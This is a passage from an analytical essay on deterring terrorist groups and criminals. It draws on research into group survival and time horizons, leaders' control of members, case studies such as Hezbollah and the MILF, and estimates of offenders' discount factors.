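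Rapoport also said that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth. Phillips checked this in four data sets, and the results allow a rough estimate of an established group's yearly chance of survival. If 38 per cent of groups survive the nine years after their first, and the risk of ending is the same each year, that chance is the ninth root of 0.38, or about 0.90. Multiplying it by the patience of 0.9 assumed earlier gives a discount factor of 0.81.

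| Data set | First-year survivors gone before their tenth year | Implied yearly survival chance | Discount factor if patience is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 35% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Phillips | 58% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Jones and Libicki | 62% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Dugan | 78% | 0.85 | 0.76 |

In the model of restraint with its original payoffs, a group needs a discount factor above 0.5 to hold back when victims trace every attack, and above 0.8 when they trace one in four. Established groups pass the first threshold in all four data sets and the second in three. A new group with a 48 per cent chance of lasting the year has a discount factor of only 0.43, so it would attack even if victims always traced its attacks. On these figures, the usual picture of terrorists with no future fits groups in their first year much better than groups that have lasted ten years.

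The estimates may be wrong in either direction. A group that gives up violence disappears from the data even if its members are alive and well. Shapiro's review credits Audrey Cronin, a historian of terrorism, with identifying nine ways groups end, about half of which involve a deliberate decision. Such endings make groups' prospects look worse than they were. But a group's leader, like a president, may have a shorter future than his organisation. His expectations also matter more than the historical average, and a founder who knew the odds might still believe his group was an exception.

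Lifespan also matters to the dispute over groups' purposes. The 28 groups in Abrahms's sample had been active since 1978 on average, and only four dated from after 1990. These were groups that had lasted, and their members may have wanted different things from the members of a group that collapsed after six months.

### Can leaders control their followers?

Many secret organisations keep accounts, personnel files and organisation charts, even though written records can lead the police to their members. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) introduces this puzzle with a letter from the late 1990s that the American military later captured. In it, al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, complained to an explosives expert called Abu Khabab about his travel expenses. Abu Khabab had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip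 to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000, and kept the rest, saying that he was entitled to it.

Shapiro's explanation in *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, as summarized in Marone's (2014) review, is that leaders need to control followers who do not always share their aims. Leaders have to delegate attacks and fundraising to followers, who may steal, avoid danger or choose targets that suit themselves. To prevent this, leaders have to check on them, but the police might discover any report, receipt or meeting. This makes it hard to tighten control of money and targets without losing secrecy.

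Keeping records harmed the Basque separatist group ETA. In November 1986 French police found a large store of its documents in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. When the French captured one of its top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the organisation.

Shapiro and Siegel give several reasons why a leader might risk keeping records. When a bomb fails to go off, he cannot tell whether the bomber was careless or unlucky unless he knows how earlier jobs went, because luck plays a large part in any single attack. He may not be able to dismiss a poor performer either, because few people are willing to do the work and every new recruit is a security risk. If the police capture the leader, his successor will not know whom to trust unless somebody kept a record.

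Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups, from late nineteenth-century Russian Marxists to recent Islamists, to see how common these problems are. In 57 of them, the writer described significant trouble with members whose aims or conduct differed from what the leaders wanted. In 65, the group had at least three levels of authority, and in 25 it monitored members in ways that endangered its own security. People who write memoirs are not typical members, and the collection includes few Islamists. Shapiro and Siegel think memoirs are more likely to understate the paperwork than to exaggerate it, since readers find it dull.

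The files are also indirect evidence about time horizons. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, a leader can get more effort out of his followers by threatening to punish them later, but only if both sides remember what happened before. The threat of later punishment restrains governments in the same way. Leaders who expected their group to vanish within months would gain little from keeping disciplinary records, so those who kept them probably expected their groups to last.

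Control varies between groups. According to Shapiro, four things affect how badly a group suffers from the dilemma: how far its members' wishes differ from the leaders', how selective the group needs to be in its violence, how unsure members are about which attacks would help the cause, and how much pressure the government applies. Shapiro's review also cites the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who argues that groups with plenty of money or natural resources to hand out attract opportunists, who are harder to discipline.

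The Provisional IRA does not fit the theory well. Between 1976 and 1979 it reorganised its fighters into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the IRA had found a new way to organise itself, and that such innovations are rare among terrorists. Marone is not fully satisfied and asks whether good organisation can ease the trade-off more often than Shapiro allows.

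Weak control over operatives can ruin a strategy that leaders have planned carefully. Shapiro's review cites al-Qaeda in Iraq's excessive public violence against other Sunni organisations as an example of this control problem. Abrahms has since argued that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians as they become more distant from the leadership and more independent of it. Weak control makes a group harder to deter, and it makes a ceasefire less reliable if dissenters can break away.

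Governments can make a group less able to plan. A leader who fears capture has reason to meet his followers less often and write less down, so police pressure may weaken his control as well as shorten his expected future. That may suit a government that can destroy the group, but it is worse for one that hopes to deter the group or negotiate with it.

### Who can carry out a long plan?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the clearest example of a non-state actor planning over several years. Besides the recruiting and flying lessons already described, the operation needed around $500,000, according to the official American inquiry. Schneier notes that several of the hijackers had originally hoped to fight in Chechnya but lacked the right papers. Much of the planning ability belonged to al-Qaeda as an organisation, which could find a use for people whose own plans had failed.

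Few groups can start with an operation of that size. According to one theory in Shapiro's review, groups with little capital begin with small attacks they can pay for out of current income, and take on larger and riskier ones as their funds grow. If that is right, a new group's funds may limit the size of its attacks more than its ambitions do.

Aum Shinrikyo shows that money and time may still not be enough. The religious cult wanted to seize power in Japan and bring on the apocalypse. It had considerable funds and members with scientific training, and it worked on chemical and biological weapons for years. In 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Its biological programme failed, although NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive that a non-state group has run to date.

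Much of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study of the difficulties the cult ran into. The research included extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The interviewees had strong motives to justify or excuse themselves, but only they could explain what had gone wrong.

Aum kept working through repeated setbacks, so it did not fail for lack of patience. It could not turn its money, effort and scientific training into a weapon that worked as intended, and that failure saved lives. Al-Qaeda's hijackers relied on skills that a commercial flying school could teach, whereas Aum attempted something that few people anywhere knew how to do. We therefore have to judge an actor's planning ability against a particular task. Aum is only one case and few comparable cases exist, so we cannot infer from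 it how often a similar group would fail.

Lone attackers have no organisation to make up for what they lack. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, coded 198 features of how 55 lone attackers behaved before their attacks. Most were bad at keeping their plans secret, and they generally gave away their motives or capabilities months, sometimes years, in advance. Most also kept up social ties. RUSI (2016), a British defence institute, built a database of 120 lone attackers from across Europe and likewise found that they had often announced their intention to commit a terrorist act.

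The long interval between the first signs and the attack suggests that many lone attackers do not act on impulse, though they may not spend all of that time preparing. A man may talk about violence for two years and buy a knife the day before he uses it. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) compared 33 cases from North America and Europe between 1986 and 2015, and found that how attackers planned was linked to how they became radicalised.

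It is hard to tell why someone would talk to his friends about an attack he is planning. He may be bad at keeping secrets, may half hope that they will stop him, or may not care about being caught. A threat of prison could work in the first two cases but probably not in the third. Research on organisations does not settle the question for lone attackers, because a group can overrule an unstable member but nobody can overrule someone acting alone. Phillips says that the supposed lack of a link between terrorism and mental illness is less straightforward for lone attackers than for others.

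The table below applies the four meanings of "cannot plan over time" to six types of actor. The rows on armed groups and lone attackers draw on the research above and on the Congolese evidence. The row on cults relies heavily on Aum. The entries for gangs and failed states are inferences from how such actors earn money and hold power. The lifespan data include a few drug cartels but do not separate them from political groups.

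| Actor | Patience | Survival chance | Planning ability | Control of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that holds territory | Can be high while it expects to keep collecting taxes | Fair, until an army drives it out | High enough to run courts and tax systems | Fair, since it can watch and punish its members openly |
| Clandestine cell | Unclear, because members may want a distant political goal or daily companionship | Poor in the first year, much better afterwards | Ranges from crude attacks to 11 September | Limited by the need for secrecy |
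| Profit-seeking gang | Higher where income is steady, lower where rivals may seize it | Often poor for leaders, though the business may outlast them | Good for routine crime, uncertain for unfamiliar tasks | Depends on the leader's power to pay and punish |
| Apocalyptic cult | Will work for years, but may place no value on the world after its goal | Fair until it attacks | Ambitious but error-ridden in Aum's case | Probably strong while members believe in the leader |
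| Lone attacker | Intentions often last for months, but he may not care what follows the attack | Poor once he attacks, if he expects to die or go to prison | Usually poor, especially at secrecy | Does not apply |
| Failed-state authority | Low if its rulers expect to fall soon | The country will probably last, but its rulers may not | Limited by weak institutions | Weak by definition |

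## Have threats of punishment restrained non-state groups?

A militia that taxes villages could lose its income, a volunteer for a suicide attack could see his cause defeated, and the businessman who pays for the explosives could lose his money or his freedom. A threat that deters one of them may not deter the others, so when threats have failed, governments may have threatened the wrong thing.

### Matching the threat to the group

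Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups into four categories using two characteristics. The first is motivation, meaning how much members value their political goals compared with life, liberty, property and social standing. The second is whether the government making the threat could accept some of what the group wants.

| | The government could accept some of the group's aims | The group's aims are directly opposed to the government's |
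|---|---|---|
| Weaker motivation | Threaten members' lives, freedom or property | Threaten members' lives, freedom or property |
| Stronger motivation | Put the group's political aims at risk | Punishment will not deter, so use force and expect a temporary lull at best |

Denial can help in all four cells.

The upper row includes many people who work for fanatical organisations. A large attack needs financiers and suppliers as well as bombers, and some of them are much less committed. Financiers also have property that investigators can find. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a government should spend more on pursuing them than justice for one attack would warrant, because other financiers are watching. The United States missed such a chance in 1985, after Palestinian gunmen hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Italy released the leader of the group responsible, and the Americans were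 unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of preventing his release.

A smaller risk of punishment can also be enough to deter an attacker if it applies early in a plot. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that he values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 200 if punished. Just before an attack with an even chance of success, he expects to gain 50, so the risk of punishment must exceed one in four to stop him. When he is deciding whether to join, the plot might have only a one in twenty chance of success. He then expects to gain 5, so a risk above one in forty is enough. But early preparations are also the hardest to detect.

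Deterring strongly motivated groups requires a different threat. Most of the organisations on the American terrorist list are fighting mainly over one country or region. The United States could change the outcome of such a conflict by giving the local government money and weapons, or by blocking the group's fundraising abroad. The more the group cares about its cause, the more this threat should worry it. In return for restraint, the United States can offer to stay out of the conflict, which works because it can withdraw the offer later. Releasing prisoners gives much less leverage, since a government cannot easily recapture them.

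Few groups belong in the last cell. Trager and Zagorcheva put only parts of al-Qaeda there, judging from the American point of view. A threat might persuade such a group to stop small attacks while it prepares a large one. The pause gives the government time to destroy the group, but it can also make officials complacent.

A government that faces several groups may not have the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it should threaten to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each group tries to be a little less violent than the others. But groups that compete for supporters through violence have an incentive to be more violent than their rivals, and the theory does not establish which incentive would be stronger.

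### A test in the Philippines

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was fighting for self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. It kept fighting after the army overran its main base in 2000, which suggests it was strongly motivated. According to intelligence officials, it had also opened a camp to foreign fighters at Osama bin Laden's request. The United States cared a great deal about the group's help to foreign fighters but had little stake in how the Philippines governed its south, so the MILF was the kind of group that a threat to its political aims might deter.

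After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) added to the American list of terrorist organisations. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF would lose $30 million in aid for its region unless it cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah, a South-East Asian group that worked with al-Qaeda. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of Jemaah Islamiah and al-Qaeda. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence on kidnapping gangs, including information about its own former members.

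Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the treatment of Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group funded largely by ransoms. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers tried to destroy it and free three hostages. They killed several hundred members and rescued one hostage, but the other two died. Most of the leaders survived and moved to another island, where a new series of bombings began.

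A group that does nothing may never have wanted to act, which is a common problem in research on deterrence. The MILF case avoids this problem because the MILF had already helped al-Qaeda, and the new threats followed events outside its control. But the result was less clear than the promise of 2002 suggests. Press reports date the warning about aid to October 2003, eleven months after the promise, so the Americans evidently still believed that the MILF had not cut its links. Abu Sayyaf is also a poor comparison. It kidnaps for money, so it should belong in the upper row, where threats to life and property work. The operation against it was an attempt to destroy it, so its survival shows the limits of force but little about how it would have responded to a conditional threat.

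### Ten conflicts over two centuries

Two Pentagon offices commissioned a broader study, *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (Payne, Bar and colleagues, 2008), which compared ten conflicts between governments and non-state groups, from the Barbary pirates of North Africa to the Chechen war. The study counted a group as deterred if it could have continued its attacks but refrained, at least for a time. It also recorded how each group was organised, what the group wanted, and which threats, defences and inducements the government used.

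They concluded that governments had deterred some groups some of the time. The table shows their main examples.

| Group | What it stopped or limited | What complicates the case |
|---|---|---|
| Tripoli, from 1805 | Attacks on American merchant ships | The United States also paid its ruler, and attacks resumed when the War of 1812 occupied the American navy |
| Pancho Villa's Mexican revolutionaries, from 1916 | Attacks on American territory and interests | The Americans had set out to kill or capture Villa, and failed |
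| Irish Republican Army, 1921 | Its war for full independence | Britain conceded limited self-rule |
| Tribes in British-ruled Iraq, 1920s | Revolts against British authority | The tribes learned to cope with air raids, which then had less effect |
| Red Army Faction and Red Brigades, 1970s and 1980s | Their campaigns in West Germany and Italy | Years in hiding had demoralised the members and broken up the groups |
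| Hezbollah, 2000 to 2006 | Most attacks on Israel from Lebanon | Restraint ended in a war |

Threats of punishment rarely worked alone. Denial played a large part in most of the successes, and governments often added an inducement. For example, the Red Army Faction stopped kidnapping people to exchange for prisoners once West Germany refused to trade. The case of Aum Shinrikyo hardly tested deterrence, because the Japanese authorities recognised the danger too late.

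Payne and colleagues found that deterrence was more likely to work when a group had a central leadership that controlled its operations and no outside patron with much influence over its behaviour. It also helped if the government could reach the territory where the group operated, and if the group's aims were not too immediate or absolute for it to accept a delay or a compromise.

These circumstances largely fit the conditions for deterrence set out at the beginning, as two of the ten conflicts illustrate. In 1921 the Irish Republican Army's leader, Michael Collins, could accept an agreement that fell short of independence and enforce it on most of his side. Yasser Arafat's Fatah had less control over its local commanders and faced a rival, Hamas, that rejected compromise.

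The list is still only a judgement drawn from ten varied cases, and nobody has tested it on new ones. Hezbollah held back for six years despite having a powerful patron in Iran. Tripoli was a non-state actor only in a loose sense. Its ruler had a port, a fleet and a government that the Americans threatened to overthrow, so the success there was much more like deterring a state than deterring a hidden cell.

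It is also unclear how much of this restraint came from threats. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that governments in these conflicts seldom aimed to deter. Governments usually wanted to destroy the group and settled for its good behaviour when they could not. A group under attack may stop because it fears further attacks, or because it has run out of people and weapons. The Red Army Faction seems to have declined at least partly from exhaustion.

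Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, argues that actions taken to defeat a group are not in themselves deterrence. He also distinguishes deterring a particular kind of attack from persuading a group to give up terrorism as its main method. A government can do the first without the second, as Israel did for long periods with Hezbollah.

### Israel and Hezbollah

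Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, has its own army, runs social services, wins seats in parliament and claims to protect a large community. It therefore has more to lose than most armed groups, and its leaders have had good reason to think years ahead.

In the early 1990s, Israel and Hezbollah answered attacks on their fighters by striking civilians on the other side. In 1996 Israel tried to break Hezbollah with a bombardment that drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes and killed 102 people sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah still fired hundreds of rockets into northern Israel. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, then brokered an agreement that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians.

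Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, so Israel had not deterred all of its violence. But Trager and Zagorcheva, writing shortly before the 2006 war, judged that the agreement had generally kept the conflict limited. Each side preferred a limited war to one in which neither held back.

Threats restrained Israel as well as Hezbollah. In 1992 Israel killed Hezbollah's secretary general, Abbas al-Musawi, and in 1994 it abducted another Lebanese militant leader and bombed a Hezbollah training camp. According to Payne and colleagues, Hezbollah retaliated by bombing the Israeli embassy and a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. From 1994 until the 2006 war, Israel refrained from killing Hezbollah's senior leaders.

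When Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000, it threatened to respond forcefully to any attack. For six years, Hezbollah mostly kept within tacit limits. It tested those limits with small operations in the Shebaa Farms, a disputed strip of land that Israel still occupied, and Israel responded mildly. Payne and colleagues think that these mild responses and Israel's failure to repeat its threats convinced Hezbollah's leaders that Israel would tolerate a kidnapping. In July 2006, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel went to war.

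The war displaced around 900,000 people in Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known what it would lead to. He had an obvious motive to say this to people who had lost their homes, but the statement fits his conduct since 2000. It suggests that he took Israeli retaliation into account but badly underestimated it. Six years of mild Israeli responses had reduced the punishment he expected, although Israel's ability to punish him had not changed.

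The border was then mostly quiet for seventeen years. Hezbollah acquired far more rockets in that time, so Israel also had more reason to avoid a war. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, Hezbollah opened fire in support of Hamas. Nasrallah almost certainly remembered the 2006 war, but staying out had probably begun to threaten Hezbollah's reputation, which rested on fighting Israel. Even then, both sides kept most of the fighting near the border for eleven months, although it drove tens of thousands of people from their homes on each side.

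Israel abandoned those limits in September 2024. It detonated thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members, killed Nasrallah in an air strike and then invaded southern Lebanon. A ceasefire began on 27 November. During 2025 Israel kept troops at five points inside Lebanon and regularly bombed what it called Hezbollah targets, while Hezbollah hardly ever fired back.

This restraint is weaker evidence for deterrence than the years after 2006, even though it might look like the most complete success of the conflict. Israel kept bombing while Hezbollah held its fire, so Hezbollah had no assurance that holding back would keep it safe. It had also lost most of its senior commanders and many of its weapons, and the fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 had cut its main supply route from Iran. Weakness probably explains much of its behaviour in 2025, and some of the rest may have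 been a decision to wait and rebuild. In the years after 2006, by contrast, Hezbollah was growing stronger and could have attacked at any time.

### What happened to the number of attacks?

Case studies depend heavily on guesses about what leaders were thinking. Another approach is to count attacks before and after a government acts. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) did this for six major British measures between 1969 and 1992 in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*. Their hazard model estimated the risk of a new attack at any given time and how much each measure raised or lowered it.

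Three of the measures seemed to raise the risk of attacks by Irish republicans, two had no apparent effect and one lowered it, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The one that lowered it was Operation Motorman in 1972, when the army used more than 30,000 troops to retake districts that republicans had barricaded against the police and soldiers. The operation took away places where armed groups had been able to work openly, so the fall in attacks may owe as much to denial as to fear of punishment.

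The Israeli army demolished houses in the Palestinian territories for two reasons, which allows a closer look at punishment. Punitive demolitions targeted the homes of suicide bombers and of people whom Israel accused of helping them. Precautionary demolitions cleared places from which gunmen might fire, regardless of what the owners had done. Israel could not punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, so the punitive policy relied on his concern for his family.

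Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, matched the date and place of demolitions with the home district of every Palestinian suicide attacker between 2000 and 2005. They compared changes within districts to remove the effect of permanent differences between them, and controlled for events that affected all districts at once. A one standard deviation rise in punitive demolitions reduced the number of suicide attackers from an average district by 11.7 per cent in the following month, while a one standard deviation rise in precautionary demolitions increased it by 48.7 per cent.

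The second estimate uses data from only 2004 and 2005, and a standard deviation may represent a different number of houses for each policy, so the two percentages do not show which policy had the larger effect per house. The difference in the direction of the effects is more informative. In an earlier version of the study, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2010) also reported that the deterrent effect faded with time and distance.

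An Israeli army committee had opposed the punitive policy, partly on moral grounds. The general who led it told The New Republic that most of the security professionals wanted to continue, because they had seen families turn in relatives who were planning attacks. His committee had not studied the effects scientifically. Later evidence supports the professionals' view on suicide attacks. But the policy made families homeless for something a relative had done, and human rights organisations called it a war crime. Benmelech and colleagues caution that the policy might have increased other kinds of attack, which they did not measure.

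### Why punishment can backfire

Researchers call it backlash when a government's attempt to suppress violence increases it. The two kinds of demolition suggest one way this happens. A family had a reason to stop a son from becoming a bomber if that would save its house, but a family whose house stood in the wrong place could lose it whatever the son did. In the inequality from the beginning, punitive demolitions raise q, the chance of suffering after an attack, while precautionary demolitions raise r, the chance of suffering anyway. Deterrence depends on the gap between q and r. Indiscriminate destruction narrows that gap and so undermines the assurance that people who refrain from attacks will be spared, even if the government never intended it as punishment.

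Anger can add to the effect. People who have lost a home or a relative may want revenge, which makes attacks more valuable to them and brings armed groups more recruits. They may also stop giving information to the police, which makes it harder to punish the right person next time. Some groups exploit this. Payne and colleagues describe how the Irish Republican Army provoked British reprisals to unite the Irish population behind it and trouble the consciences of politicians in London.

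Pressure may also push groups together or move the violence elsewhere. After Western governments labelled the communist New People's Army of the Philippines a terrorist group and froze its foreign assets, the group announced that it would join forces with the MILF. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success against Islamic Jihad may have encouraged one of its leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri, to turn to international targets alongside bin Laden.

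Indiscriminate violence can reduce attacks, at least in the short run. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) cites research on Chechnya which found that it reduced insurgent attacks by about 24 per cent over three months. Such violence might frighten civilians into withholding help or disrupt the insurgents' operations. The paper also cites work on protests in Iran which found that repression reduced protest at first and increased it later. Researchers who look at only the first few months could therefore miss a delayed backlash and conclude that the violence worked.

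### Adding a reward for restraint

Dugan and Chenoweth's own study asks whether governments should pay more attention to what people gain by not attacking. Let G be the value of a reward for restraint and s the chance of receiving it, and suppose that an attacker would forfeit it. An attack then looks worthwhile only when

p × B > (q − r) × C + s × G

In the earlier example, a group that distrusted the government expected to gain 50 by attacking and to suffer only 20 more in punishment, so it attacked. Offering a reward of 80 for not attacking, which the group thinks it has an even chance of receiving, adds 40 to what it expects to lose by attacking. That loss is now 60, which exceeds the gain of 50, so the group doesn't attack even though the punishment is the same.

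To compare rewards with punishments, Dugan and Chenoweth used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli actions towards Palestinians between June 1987 and December 2004. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. Conciliatory actions could be as modest as allowing developers to build better wells. Dugan and Chenoweth compared monthly totals of these actions with 1,208 Palestinian attacks, using a method meant to account for the influence of attacks on Israel's actions.

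Dugan and Chenoweth found that Israeli repressive actions did not reduce Palestinian attacks in any of the three periods they studied, and sometimes increased them. During the first Palestinian uprising and the peace process that followed, a few conciliatory actions in a month led to more attacks, but larger numbers led to fewer. In the second uprising, from 2000, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory actions increased. Dugan and Chenoweth expected rewards to work best when they reached ordinary Palestinians, on whom armed groups depend for money and recruits. A commentary published by START, a terrorism research centre, reports that attacks were lower in the month after Israel had made many conciliatory gestures towards civilians.

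This seems to contradict the finding that punitive demolitions reduced suicide attacks during the second uprising. Both could be true, because Dugan and Chenoweth combined many kinds of repression and counted all types of attack, which could hide a targeted measure's small, short-lived effect on suicide bombing. Their result also has weaknesses. Israel may have been more generous when it expected calm, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out. The data on attacks for 1993, the year of the first Oslo peace agreement, had been lost.

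The results for small numbers of concessions suggest that one friendly gesture is unlikely to change much. Palestinians had little reason to trust that a single concession would last, and Dugan and Chenoweth argue that such trust takes time to build. Villagers will treat the years of benefit from a new well as a reason for restraint only if they expect to keep using it.

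## What deters people who give the future little weight?

The promise of a well that will last twenty years, or the threat of twenty years in prison, does little to sway someone who barely thinks beyond next month. Economists and criminologists have measured the patience of ordinary offenders, who also choose between a gain now and a possible punishment later. Their results suggest that impatient people respond to some threats but not others.

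### Why the last years of a sentence hardly count

Suppose that every year in prison is equally unpleasant while it lasts, and count the first year as one unit of punishment. To an offender with a yearly discount factor of 0.7, the second year weighs 0.7 units at the time of the crime, the third weighs 0.49, and so on. With a discount factor of d, a sentence of n years weighs

(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

At a discount factor of 0.7, a ten-year sentence weighs about 3.2 units and a twenty-year sentence about 3.3. Even life imprisonment could not weigh more than 3.33. The table compares three other discount factors. The first is a conventional assumption in economics, and the other two come from studies of offenders in Italy and Florida.

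| Yearly discount factor | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (conventional) | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.74 (Italy) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.022 (Florida) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Punishment is also uncertain, and it takes time to arrive. If the chance of punishment is q and it begins D years after the crime, its weight becomes

q × dᴰ × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

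An offender with a discount factor of 0.7 gives each year 70 per cent of the weight of the year before. If he faces a one in five chance of a ten-year sentence starting a year from now, the threat carries about 0.45 times the weight of a certain year in prison starting today. Doubling the sentence would add only 3 per cent to that weight, while starting it immediately would add 43 per cent and doubling the chance of punishment would double it. One year in prison for certain would be a bigger threat to him than a one in four chance of life.

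### How impatient are offenders?

In 1966, nearly every 13-year-old at school in the Stockholm area answered a question about whether they would prefer a sum worth about $140 in 2013 prices now or ten times as much in five years. Anyone who chooses the smaller sum apparently has a yearly discount factor below 0.63, and 13 per cent of the children leaned towards that choice. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) linked the answers of 13,606 children to official records of their offences up to the age of 31. The impatient children were more likely to become offenders. The association was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime, and it was clearest for property crime. Impatience predicted whether people would offend at all better than it predicted how often.

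The money was hypothetical, and some children may have chosen the smaller sum because they doubted that they would get the larger one. It is hard to tell distrust from impatience here, as it is when an armed group rejects a government's promise.

A mass release of prisoners in Italy in the summer of 2006 allowed a more direct estimate. Parliament pardoned more than 20,000 inmates who had less than three years left to serve, over a third of the prison population. If a released prisoner received a new sentence of at least two years, he would also have to serve the time he had been let off. Two men with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, only because one had entered prison earlier.

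Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22 per cent returned to prison. Each extra year of a future sentence deterred the men less than the one before, whereas the effect would have stayed constant if they had cared equally about every year. From the rate of this decline, Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated a yearly discount factor of 0.74, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. At that value, doubling a five-year sentence makes it weigh 22 per cent more to the offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it weigh 5 per cent more.

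Impatience may not explain all of this. Italy has granted a collective pardon or amnesty about once every five years since the Second World War, though less often recently, so a man facing a long sentence had some reason to think he would not serve all of it. Estimated patience also differed widely between types of offender. People convicted of organising prostitution had an estimated discount factor of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for everyone else, while drug offenders were at the low end with about 0.70. Organising prostitution means running a business, so this fits the idea that criminals with a steady income look further ahead. The pardon excluded people convicted of terrorism, so the study has no estimate of their patience.

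In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) tracked about 64,000 young people in Florida who had been arrested at least once before they were 17, and found much less concern for the future. Florida tries most offenders under 18 in juvenile courts and older offenders in harsher adult courts. At 18, the chance that an arrest would lead to an adult jail or prison sentence jumped from about 3 to 17 per cent, and the expected time behind bars rose by about 230 per cent. Little else changes overnight at 18, so a sudden drop in serious crime at that age would have been good evidence of deterrence.

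The odds of offending fell by only 1.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the data rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. In Lee and McCrary's model, such a small response implies a discount factor of at most 0.022, although they could not statistically exclude higher values. Taken literally, someone with that discount factor would rather have a dollar today than forty dollars in a year. Some of the teenagers may not have realised how much the penalties had increased, and Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite an American survey in which young people underestimated the change. Lee and McCrary reply that everyone in their sample had already been arrested and so had probably learned something about the courts.

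Adult sentences did prevent some crime in Florida, but by confining people rather than deterring them. People arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer offences over the next 30 days than people arrested just before, because more of them were locked up.

Other researchers have found that longer sentences deter more than this, though some of the effects are still small. Lee and McCrary cite estimates that crime falls by between 0.06 and 0.74 per cent when sentences become 1 per cent longer. The highest estimate comes from an earlier study of the Italian pardon, where the threat was at most three extra years. Some of the lowest come from studies of California's "three strikes" law, which raised the expected sentence for certain repeat offenders from about 5 years to about 22 and reduced their offending by about 20 per cent.

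Discounting may explain part of this gap. At a discount factor of 0.74, a sentence of 22 years weighs only about 28 per cent more than one of 5 years. A 20 per cent fall in crime would then be quite a strong response to the threat as offenders perceived it. The law still added around 17 years of prison per person to get that response, and offenders would have ignored nearly all of that extra time when deciding whether to commit the crime.

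Violent people may not be as impatient as thieves. Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Value preference in forensic population*, reviewed 25 studies of people who had broken the law. They found that impatience was associated with crime in general, but that its link with violence was "tenuous". In one of the studies, of 146 former prisoners, impatience was associated with reactive criminal thinking but not with proactive criminal thinking. Someone who spends months preparing a bombing may give the future much more weight than someone who starts a fight in a bar.

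Some experiments in the review also suggest that patience can change. Forty American prisoners who watched another person choose larger, later rewards made more patient choices themselves for up to a month. Choosing delayed rewards in an experiment is very different from giving up crime, but the result does mean that a single measurement of a person's discount factor may not stay accurate.

### Certainty and speed

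The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that swift and certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. Most modern research supports him on certainty. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues more narrowly that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, but notes that people's estimates of risk do not always affect whether they break rules.

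Discounting helps explain the ranking. A higher chance of punishment gives more weight to every year of the sentence, including the first, which even an impatient offender cares about, while a longer sentence only adds years at the end. There is also usually more room to raise the chance of punishment than to add weight by lengthening the sentence. In the Italian data, police identified a suspect in about 23 per cent of crimes on average, so the chance of being caught could in principle rise fourfold. At a discount factor of 0.74, a ten-year sentence already carries about 95 per cent of the weight that any prison term could have.

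Discounting explains less about the effect of punishing quickly. At an annual discount factor of 0.74, delaying a punishment by a month reduces its weight by only about 2.5 per cent, so speeding up a court by a few weeks should hardly matter. For someone as impatient as the Florida estimate implies, the same delay would reduce it by 27 per cent. Quick punishment might also work by convincing the offender that the authorities are watching him.

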